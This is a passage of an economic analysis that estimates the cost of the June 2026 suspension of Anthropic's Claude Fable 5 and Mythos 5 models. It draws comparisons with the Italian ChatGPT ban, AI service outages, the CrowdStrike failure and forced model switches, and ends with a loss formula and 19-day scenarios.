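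There are almost no documented losses at named firms, and none with a dollar figure. Ashish Tandon, chief executive of Indusface, told Business Standard that a technology "hundreds of millions already used, paid for and ran in production" had vanished within 90 minutes. He described a loss of trust in foreign suppliers but gave no cost to his own business. The published times suggest the withdrawal took longer than 90 minutes, and hundreds of millions of paying users is almost certainly wrong for a model that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic also wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that describes how many people could have used it, not how many did. The Business Standard article said developers and companies in India had only just begun experimenting with it.

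This silence is weak evidence that the losses were small. An angry customer with large losses would have had an eager audience that month, but few companies would want to advertise that their product had depended on one model.

The organizations using Mythos 5 may have lost more. They were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and no public substitute had the same abilities. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access after the 26 June approval, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. A two-week delay in fixing a weakness does harm only if somebody attacks it in the meantime, so the loss would be an added risk rather than a direct expense.

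### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published a figure for its loss, but its revenue limits how large the loss could have been. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11,555 million in the second quarter and $16,956 million in the third, or an average of $127 million and $184 million a day. Assuming a daily rate halfway between the two for late June, the company's total revenue over the 19 days was about $3 billion.

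Fable 5's share of that is unknown. Suppose it would have been a tenth, or $300 million. If every customer had sent the same work to Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic would have lost $150 million. If all of them had gone to competitors, it would have lost the whole $300 million, but competitors would have gained most of that, so only part of it would have been a social cost. The true share may well have been below a tenth, because the model was new and subscribers were not yet paying extra for it.

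Lost profit would have been even smaller, because serving a large model takes a great deal of computing and Anthropic could use the computers that Fable 5 left idle for other work. It was so short of computing capacity that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the following quarter.

The second-quarter results show no sign of a large loss. Before the suspension, Anthropic had projected revenue of about $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. Its revenue was 6 percent higher than projected, and its operating profit was $974 million. Even so, Anthropic might have earned more without the suspension. Revenue beat the projection by $655 million, over four times the $150 million estimate above, so an error in the projection could easily hide the loss.

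The suspension also had costs other than lost sales. Anthropic sent staff to Washington, worked on the new classifier for about two weeks, and promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. It did not put a price on these promises. Some of them extend testing that the company was already doing with the government, so only part of the expense is due to the suspension.

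Anthropic had more to lose from the suspension because it was planning to sell shares to the public for the first time. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Four days after the shutdown, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to ask whether that price allowed for a government willing to turn off the company's flagship product overnight. A 1 percent fall in that valuation would have cost shareholders about $10 billion, far more than any plausible loss of sales in June.

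### FutureSearch's before-and-after forecast

Anthropic had no traded shares in June, so no one could run an event study like those on McDonnell Douglas. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used its own forecasts in place of a share price. It had already built a financial model of Anthropic running to May 2027. On 18 June, with Fable 5 still offline, it updated the whole model and compared the results with its earlier ones. It then judged, item by item, which changes came from the suspension.

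| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue, May 2027 | $93bn | $93bn |
| Market value 90 days after the share sale, median | $1.05tn | $1.09tn |
| Market value, low end | $750bn | $627bn |
| Date of the share sale, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Date of the share sale, late end | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

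The low and late figures are the ends of an 80 percent range, so FutureSearch gave a one-in-ten chance to something worse. The suspension hardly changed the central forecasts but made the bad outcomes worse, mainly through the paperwork for the share sale. Anthropic would have to disclose the order to investors, regulators would examine the disclosure, and an extra round of questions could push the sale into 2027 or later. FutureSearch expected Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing coding assistant, to be unaffected because it ran on models the order did not cover.

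After the controls ended, FutureSearch reran the two affected forecasts. The low end of the market value recovered to about $720 billion, and the median date for the sale moved forward into November. FutureSearch concluded that half to three-quarters of the damage to the worst cases had gone. The rest remained because investors now knew that the government could impose such controls.

FutureSearch used a sensible method, asking the same questions before and after the suspension, and it made predictions that events could test. Its central estimate for Fable 5's return was 22 July, three weeks after the actual date, which fell only days inside the early end of its 80 percent range. The comparison has the same problem as the DC-10 studies, because other news arrived at the same time. SpaceX began trading on the stock market on the day of the suspension, and FutureSearch said SpaceX's high share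 price had raised its estimate for Anthropic. The median estimate rose by $40 billion. If SpaceX's debut added more than that, the suspension lowered Anthropic's value by the difference. The table can't separate the two effects, so the split rests on FutureSearch's judgment. The $123 billion fall at the low end describes only how bad an unlikely outcome might be, not an actual loss.

The suspension delayed the share sale by weeks at most. Fortune had reported in June that the sale might come as soon as the autumn. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion. The company set the final price the next day.

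### The prospectus and third-quarter revenue

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, treats the suspension as a risk, but the passages that Reuters reported from a draft give no figure for any loss. Business Standard carried that report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic recounted the June order, noted that the government had since lifted it, and warned that similar actions could follow and could bring "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome.

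The same report contains a stronger statement, that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". This refers to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, not to Fable 5. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if they come true, so the wording is a poor guide to what Anthropic expects to lose.

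Third-quarter revenue is a poor test of the suspension's effect on sales, because all but the last hours of the suspension fell in the second quarter. Early reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the previous quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the amended filing of 2 November raised this to almost $17 billion, up 47 percent, after growth of 144 percent in the second quarter. Any sales lost in June lowered the base for third-quarter growth, and so made that growth look slightly faster. If the loss was $150 million, growth without the suspension would have been 45 percent instead of 47.

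The third-quarter results don't show whether customers left in June and stayed away, because too much else was happening. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million. If the suspension had permanently driven off 2 percent of customers' spending, revenue would have fallen by about $340 million, and the accounts would not distinguish that loss from the effects of ordinary competition. The newsletter thezvi blamed the slowdown on users' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, among other things. It also cited a rule that Anthropic keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which put off some companies whether or not the model was running. Anthropic was also trying to limit distillation by other developers, which had been a source of revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue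 Growth* (2026).

Anthropic attributed that quarter's $567 million operating loss mainly to the short-term computing and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, so the loss has little to do with the suspension either.

Anthropic's customer figures have the same limitation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that at the end of September the company had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. A company growing that fast could lose several hundred large customers in June and still show an enormous increase over 12 months.

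### How far the case carries over

The suspension shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model, but it is a poor guide to what a withdrawal costs when many firms depend on the model. The MAX 9 grounding was expensive for Alaska Airlines because it had already sold tickets for those aircraft. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few of its customers can have promised their own customers anything that depended on it. They had little to rebuild, and most could go back to whatever they had been using before its release.

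They also had an unusually good fallback. Opus 4.8 cost half as much and had been Anthropic's best public model until that week. The same customers had been using it for their work until three days before the suspension. UPS also had other aircraft to turn to when it parked its MD-11s, but it had relied on the type for years and had to get through December without it.

Other features of the case may push its cost above that of an ordinary safety withdrawal. Anthropic was about to sell shares, was already fighting the government over the February ban, and could not tell investors whether it would face another such order. A provider that suspended its own model over a flaw it had found would face fewer of those doubts, though it might face others about how the flaw got through its tests.

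An order against every Claude model would have stopped Claude Code and everything companies had built on Opus and Sonnet, and put all of Anthropic's revenue, about $150 million a day, at risk. Its customers would have had to find a substitute at another company, and their losses would have depended on how long that took.

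## What outages, bans and forced switches show about dependence on AI

AI services fail often enough for researchers to measure how users cope. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, and OpenAI had 175. Each company's disruptions total 800 to 900 hours, about 5 percent of the period, though some were only partial.

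Governments and companies have also cut off people's access to AI tools on purpose. Economists treat such events as natural experiments because they take a tool away from some people and not others, for reasons outside the researchers' control. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much the tool contributed.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

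Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with 6,400 users in Austria and France. They used a difference-in-differences design:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that changed in all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

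The study counted releases, the finished versions of a program published for others to use. On a given day, about 2.4 percent of developers who listed an employer or institution published one. On the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. After that the difference disappeared. Developers who listed neither showed no effect at any point.

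The 50 percent figure is very uncertain because releases are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 10 to 90 percent. Total activity on GitHub did not measurably fall.

Italians quickly looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points. Use of a harder-to-detect form of the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9 percent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT. If so, most of the loss came from switching to a workaround, and developers had done that within two days.

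The same economists later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. Their main measure was whether a developer did any productive work on the site on a given day, which about 23 percent did. They found no significant overall effect, and their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent.

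The ban affected new and experienced developers differently. Developers with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely to be active in its first two days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced developers closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. The newcomers probably improved because ChatGPT had often given them wrong code. In one test the economists cite, 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were incorrect. Models have improved so much since then that beginners are unlikely to gain from losing one now.

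Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), put the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7 percent. It explains that such estimates are probably too low because they average the effect over all Italian users, including those who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN. If a fifth of users did, the loss among the rest would be 8.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 11 percent.

A much larger estimate comes from the stock market. According to *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of research on generative AI, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the ban period reduced total shareholder value by about 2.5 percent compared with the three months before. For a company worth 15 times its annual profit, that is more than four months of profit. A four-week block on one website cannot plausibly have cost that much. Investors may have feared wider restrictions on AI or been reacting to something else, such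 as the banking crisis that shook European shares that March.

All of these studies measure the loss of one chatbot. The Italian ban did not cover GitHub's Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, so even developers who obeyed it had substitutes.

### Losing a coding assistant for a day

By 2025 programmers depended on AI far more, and Wu's register makes it possible to test how an outage affects them. Wu studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain where traders' programs profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when a trader publishes a new program and every trade that existing programs make. The main sample covers 8,997 accounts over 650 days.

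In Wu's model, each hour that Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding services were disrupted reduced the expected number of accounts releasing a new trading program that day by about 5 percent. These reductions compound, so an eight-hour disruption cut the number to 67 percent of normal. It was 82 percent of normal the next day and 66 percent the day after, then rose to 123 percent on the third day as traders finished delayed work.

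Over the four days, traders released about 15 percent fewer programs than usual, a shortfall equal to 0.6 of a normal day's releases. The model does not track releases past the third day, so some of the missing work may have appeared later.

During outage hours, programs that traders had already published kept trading at 99 percent of their usual rate, because they react to prices within milliseconds and never call a language model while trading. The same accounts also released programs unrelated to trading at close to the normal rate.

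The estimate is imprecise because traders released only about four of these programs a day, and the margin of error on the four-day loss runs from almost nothing to 31 percent. Wu also found that liquidations, in which programs seize the collateral of borrowers who have fallen below a lending limit, ran at about a quarter of their normal rate during outages. Wu doubts that AI explains this, since liquidations come in bursts when prices move and had already slowed before some of the outages. If coincidental timing can produce a drop that large, it could also explain part of the fall in new programs.

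Traders could have switched to another company's model, but the data do not record who did. Releases fell, which suggests that many traders waited. Waiting makes sense when a service usually returns within hours. If a suspension had no end date, more traders would switch, so they would spend more on switching but lose less work per day. The figure of 5 percent per hour therefore cannot be applied to a suspension lasting weeks.

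Users may also keep some of what they learned from the tool. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

There is less evidence on office work more generally. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. They put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and a private tutor worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. Several participants also understood their work better when they did it themselves.

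Six of the ten participants were students, and nobody measured their output. The sample probably also left out the people who would have lost the most by taking part. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

Many real outages are milder than those in either study. On 18 November 2025 a networking company's faulty update blocked access to ChatGPT's website for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) reported that its phone apps and API kept working. People could still reach the same model through the apps, and products that companies had built on the model were unaffected, whereas a suspension would cut off the website, apps and API at once.

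### CrowdStrike as a benchmark

Trading programs keep running during an AI outage because programmers use AI only to write them. A customer-service chatbot calls a model for every answer, so it would stop working as soon as its provider withdrew the model. The best-documented failure of this type was a non-AI outage on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and other businesses.

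Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, published the most widely quoted estimate five days later. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that about a quarter of them had disruptions, so the average loss was about $44 million per affected company.

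| Industry | Estimated loss | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.94 billion | Three-quarters of the companies affected |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | |
| Airlines | $0.86 billion | All six companies affected, about $143 million each |
| Manufacturing | about $6 million per company | Lowest average loss |

The estimate comes from a model rather than from the companies' accounts. According to Claims Journal (2024), Parametrix combined its records of past cloud failures with live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses and its experience of what interruptions cost. Parametrix had a commercial interest in the subject, and it published the estimate before any of the companies knew their own losses. The figure covers only very large US firms. It counts business that moved from an affected company to a rival as a loss, although the rival's gain would partly offset that loss in the social cost.

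Delta Air Lines was still cancelling thousands of flights days after the update, and the US Transportation Department opened an investigation, according to a CNN report that Picciano reposted. Delta later told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million but saved $50 million on fuel, for a net loss of about $500 million. That is more than half of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines together.

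Parametrix's airline total equals 1.7 days of the airlines' revenue. Delta lost much more than its share because it needed about five days to get its crews and aircraft back in position, while its competitors recovered sooner. The fault was the same for all of them, but how quickly each recovered depended on its own systems.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's main claims to proceed. If the limit held, Delta would bear at least 98 percent of its loss, whereas Boeing's compensation for the 737 MAX may have covered most of what airlines lost. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion in losses, and Gorelick (2024) reported that other analysts also expected the vast majority of losses to be uninsured.

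The CrowdStrike outage may overstate or understate the disruption from suspending an AI model. Businesses with physical computers to repair took longer to recover, and Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* warned insurers not to rely on this event alone to model cloud failures. An AI provider can restore service to everyone at once, but it may need weeks to fix a suspended model, whereas CrowdStrike withdrew its bad update the same morning.

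### Switches with notice

When an AI model is withdrawn abruptly, users face all the expense and effort of a planned switch, and they also lose the work they can't do until a fallback is running. Forced switches that come with notice help to separate the effects of switching from those of the interruption.

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that he gave agencies already using the products six months to phase them out.

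Several departments switched away from Claude within days. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, disabled it and told them to use ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Republic World's *After Pentagon, More Agencies Switch to OpenAI*. About 100 Treasury engineers who had used Claude for coding moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. A spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. He had little reason to report problems, since the Treasury secretary had just publicly announced the change.

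The State Department could switch models easily because it had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several companies' models. But it replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated. Thousands of employees used the chatbot for summaries, drafts and translations, and any fall in quality would not have appeared in a budget. NASA used Claude for one chatbot and planned to use it for another, and it was unclear whether either had a substitute ready.

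These agencies gave up most of their six months voluntarily. Either they expected to lose little work, which is plausible for chatbots and coding tools with close substitutes, or they cared more about showing that they had obeyed.

The move also did not last. In September Anthropic extended a discount deal for federal agencies to the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) then reported a broader deal with 40 percent off the price of usage.

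Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models, faced a narrower cut. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the tool because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI said was the longest notice its contract allowed.

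Cursor had plenty of alternatives to OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic and that the two companies were talking, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) said many readers did not need to change anything yet, because OpenAI had set out other ways to use its models inside Cursor.

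Most of the loss would fall on users who preferred OpenAI's models, and on Cursor if it could no longer offer the newest ones. OpenAI had ruled out supplying future models. With only 5 percent of traffic affected and eleven weeks to prepare, interruptions should cause almost no lost work, but programmers who prefer the missing model would still have to use a worse tool or reach the model in a more awkward way.

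Scheduled retirements are the most routine forced switches. The 76 days Cursor got were closer to Anthropic's 60-day minimum for a retirement than to OpenAI's six months. Google planned to start rerouting requests for Gemini 2.5 on 1 December 2026. Rerouting prevents the errors that follow an ordinary shutdown, but customers' software then runs on a model they may never have tested with it.

### Output lost, recovery time and switching cost

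| Quantity | Case | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost | Developers, Italian ban | 0 to 9% at first | Rival tools and VPNs available; 2023 models |
| Output lost | New trading programs, eight-hour outage | 33% that day, 15% over four days | About four programs a day |
| Output lost | Trading programs already running | About 0 | They never call a model |
| Output lost | Airlines, CrowdStrike | 1.7 days of revenue | A different technology, modelled losses |
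| Recovery time | Developers, Italian ban | About two working days | From the superseded 2023 study |
| Recovery time | Traders, eight-hour outage | Three days | Many may simply have waited |
| Recovery time | Delta, CrowdStrike | About five days | Slowest of the large airlines |
| Switching cost | Treasury engineers | Days of disruption at most | An official's description |

The figures for lost output apply only to work that uses AI. If a third of a firm's programmers rely on a suspended model and their output falls by 15 percent, the firm's programming output falls by 5 percent. A product that calls the model on every request loses 100 percent of its output until the firm connects a fallback. None of these studies measured losses for that type of product, and the CrowdStrike outage is only a rough guide to what they would be.

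People who can switch to another tool themselves can reasonably expect to recover in two to five days, but that is too optimistic for companies that have to retest a product before customers can use it again.

No case produced a switching cost in dollars, but the time involved gives a rough range. Suppose an engineer's working day costs $800. If each of the 100 Treasury engineers lost two days learning new tools, the cost was $160,000, or $1,600 per person. For a product built on a model, a high estimate of the time needed is Anthropic's 60 days' notice, or about 43 working days. Two engineers working only on the switch for that long would cost about $69,000. A firm might need far less time if it had already tested another model, or far more if a regulator had to approve the change.

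## How to estimate the cost of suspending a model

Users of a suspended model lose work until a fallback is running, and they pay to set the fallback up. One formula adds the two losses:

L = Σ V(1 − fₜ) + S

The sum runs over every day t of the suspension. V is the dollar value users get from the model on an ordinary day, and fₜ is the share of that value they recover through fallbacks on day t. S is the one-time switching cost for all users combined.

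Suppose a firm gets $10,000 of value a day from a model, and the provider suspends the model for three days. The firm recovers nothing on the first day, half on the second and 90 percent on the third, so it loses $10,000, then $5,000, then $1,000. If its engineers also spend $4,000 worth of time connecting the fallback, the suspension costs the firm $20,000 in total.

V includes the money users pay for the service. A user who pays $1 for something worth $3 to her loses $2 when it disappears, because she keeps the dollar, and the provider loses $1 in revenue. The $3 in the formula covers both losses, so adding the provider's lost revenue would count that dollar twice. The formula assumes the fallback costs about as much to run as the suspended model did.

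### How the fallback share changes with time

Fallbacks recover little at first, partly because firms do not always know where they use a model. After the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and test systems for anything that still pointed to the model.

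Evidence from outages and bans suggests that people who pick their own tools recover within two to five days. A product built on the model provides no value until its maker connects a substitute, then regains most of its value at once. Across thousands of firms, f should rise quickly and then level off below 100 percent, because substitutes do some jobs worse.

The table uses invented values for V and f. V is $100 million a day, and f starts at 50 percent, climbs steadily to 90 percent over five days and stays there.

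| Length of suspension | Average f | Total loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 58% | $84m | $42m |
| 19 days | 85% | $290m | $15m |
| 90 days | 89% | $1,000m | $11m |

The daily loss falls over time, as FedEx's did during the MD-11 grounding, so multiplying the daily cost of a short outage by the length of a long suspension would overstate the total.

The switching cost and the fallback share depend on each other, because users have to pay to switch to a fallback. Suppose a firm loses $5,000 a day without its model and would have to spend $69,000 to move its product, the high estimate from Anthropic's notice period. Moving saves money only if the suspension lasts more than 14 days. If the firm expects the model back within a week, it waits, so its switching cost and fallback share are both zero.

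The size of S is disputed. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, which tracks companies' card and invoice payments, called the cost of moving between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "minimal" (Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. But those customers chose when to move and could keep the old service running while they did.

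Firms that build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with many steps, may find it harder to switch models. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools ran their agents mainly on them, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's tools. To switch, such a company has to rebuild the system that coordinates its agents, not just change a model's name. Based on these small samples, a suspension would be harder for OpenAI's customers to work around than for Anthropic's.

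### What a day of the model is worth

V is the hardest term to measure. Economists have four ways to estimate it, and the results can differ by a factor of ten.

**Provider revenue.** Customers would not keep buying a service worth less to them than its price, so revenue is a lower bound on V. Some firms probably overpay while they experiment, but they can stop quickly because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

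Revenue leaves out free users and whatever paying users would have paid above the price. It can also change while the model's value to users stays the same. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported in November that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 21 percent in a month. If a provider cuts its prices by a fifth and usage stays the same, its revenue falls by a fifth, but users would lose just as much from a suspension.

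A provider's revenue also leaves out what people pay for products built on its models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies were spending $177 billion on AI, including $77.3 billion on AI applications (Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026)). What customers pay for an application is a better lower bound on its value than what its maker pays for the model. Adding the two would count the model bill twice, because the application maker pays it out of its revenue.

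Economists can use choice experiments to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) developed the method for free digital goods, and *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI. The 2026 study offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up every AI tool for a month, and recorded who refused.

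The economists estimated the share of users who would refuse each amount of money, which gives a demand curve. They then added up those shares for every dollar from zero to $500 to get the average value per user. If half of users refused even $500 and the other half accepted $1, the average would be about $250.

In March 2026, American users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up these tools for a month, and the median was about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. This is consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, because anyone who gives up a paid service also saves its price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited a forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. The American surplus alone was 12 times that, so the full value, including the price, was at least 13 times what consumers paid.

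Collis found a similar ratio for 2024, with a surplus of $97 billion against about $7 billion of US revenue, or 14 to 1. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

These results depend heavily on a minority of users. If everyone valued AI at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion. But 12 percent of users refused even the highest offer, $500, so the cap lowers the average. The question was also hypothetical, and people who take online surveys may rely on AI more than others do.

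The question was also about losing all AI tools at once, whereas a suspension may remove only one. The answer is therefore a reasonable measure of V, the value before any fallback, but a poor measure of the loss. Users in the survey had 2.6 AI products on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggested that the average user can easily replace one tool with another.

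**Measured productivity gains.** A third method multiplies affected workers' pay by the share of their hours that involve AI and by the extra output AI gives them in those hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI supports 1 to 7 percent of US work hours. If the share is 4 percent, the gain is 20 percent, and total US pay is roughly $15 trillion a year, AI would be worth $120 billion a year, or about $330 million a day. The daily value would be about $80 million at 1 percent of hours and about $575 million at 7 percent.

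This method's results depend on how researchers ask about hours. In the choice experiment, AI users reported that the tools supported about 20 percent of their work, although part of the gap is probably because the experiment surveyed only AI users. The estimated gains come from jobs where output is easy to count, such as customer support and programming. A worker who postpones a task until the model returns loses less than the calculation implies.

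The larger omission in a method that starts from workers' hours is much of the work that AI agents do. Menlo Ventures reported that agents now generate 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

**Input-output models.** Economists who want the effect on the whole economy often start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output by

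change in output (%) = producer's sales ÷ GDP × change in productivity (%)

A provider with sales of $67 billion a year in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion has a sales share of 0.067 percent. By Hulten's theorem, a 1 percent fall in its productivity lowers world output by 0.00067 percent, or $670 million a year, which is 1 percent of its sales. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the revenue method and gives a multiple of one.

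The theorem works because, in a competitive market, the last unit each buyer buys is worth about its price. A small disruption removes only those last units, but a suspension removes every unit, including uses that were worth many times the price.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large disruptions. It opens by comparing Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them equal weight, but losing most of the country's electricity would do more damage than losing most of Walmart. When buyers cannot easily replace a product, a shortage raises its price and its share of spending, so each further loss costs more than the one before.

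Oil in the 1970s shows the size of the effect. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. Hulten's theorem, which uses the initial share, puts the damage from the oil shocks at 0.23 percent of world output, which implies that oil productivity fell by about 12 percent. Multiplying that fall by the average of the two shares, about 5 percent, gives a loss of 0.6 percent, close to Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of 0.61 percent.

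Their correction can also lower the estimated loss. Products from different industries are usually poor substitutes, but firms in the same industry often sell close substitutes. Baqaee and Farhi concluded that the basic theorem understates the harm when an industry fails and overstates it when a single firm does. Suspending one AI provider should therefore cost less than its revenue suggests, and suspending the whole industry should cost more.

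A later study of Belgian manufacturers gives a rare measurement of what losing a supplier costs after a firm has adjusted. Baqaee reports that each 1 percent of suppliers lost raised unit costs by around 0.3 percent of variable costs. If that 1 percent refers to spending, the loss is about 30 cents for each dollar spent with the missing supplier. That is far below the 12 dollars of surplus per dollar in the choice experiment, though ordinary industrial suppliers may be easier to replace than a leading AI model.

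| Method | What it measures | Main bias for a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Provider revenue | What users pay | Too low: leaves out free users and value above the price |
| Choice experiments | What individuals would accept to go without all AI | Probably too high for business use, which costs more per user |
| Productivity gains | Extra output from people who use AI | Too low for agents, too high for work that can wait |
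| Hulten's theorem | Sales as a share of the economy | Too high for one firm with close rivals, too low for a whole industry |

### Three 19-day scenarios

The three scenarios last 19 days, as the Fable 5 suspension did, and leave out S. They start from a provider that earns $16.8 billion a quarter, or about $183 million a day. The quarterly figure is the third-quarter revenue Anthropic gave investors in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. The scenarios assume that users value the service at three times what they pay, which makes V about $548 million a day for the whole provider.

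| Scenario | V per day | Average f | Calculation ($m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one model with 40% of the provider's revenue | $219m | 85% | 219 × 0.15 × 19 | $0.6bn |
| B: all of the provider's models | $548m | 50% | 548 × 0.50 × 19 | $5.2bn |
| C: several providers with three times that revenue | $1,643m | 10% | 1,643 × 0.90 × 19 | $28bn |

In A, most users move to another of the provider's own models. In B, they have to go to a competitor. In C, the same flaw affects every leading model, so only smaller and cheaper models remain. This might happen because attackers have found a technique that works on all the leading models, or because developers trained their models on one another's answers.

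The loss in C is 45 times the loss in A. The revenue at stake is only 7.5 times as large, and the rest of the difference arises because users in C have almost no alternatives.

Fable 5 is the closest real case to A. If, as guessed earlier, it would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $155 million a day in late June, A's other assumptions give a loss of about $130 million. Most of its users had been working with the fallback three days before, so 95 percent is a more realistic recovery rate. That cuts the estimate to about $45 million.

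### Replacing the assumptions with evidence

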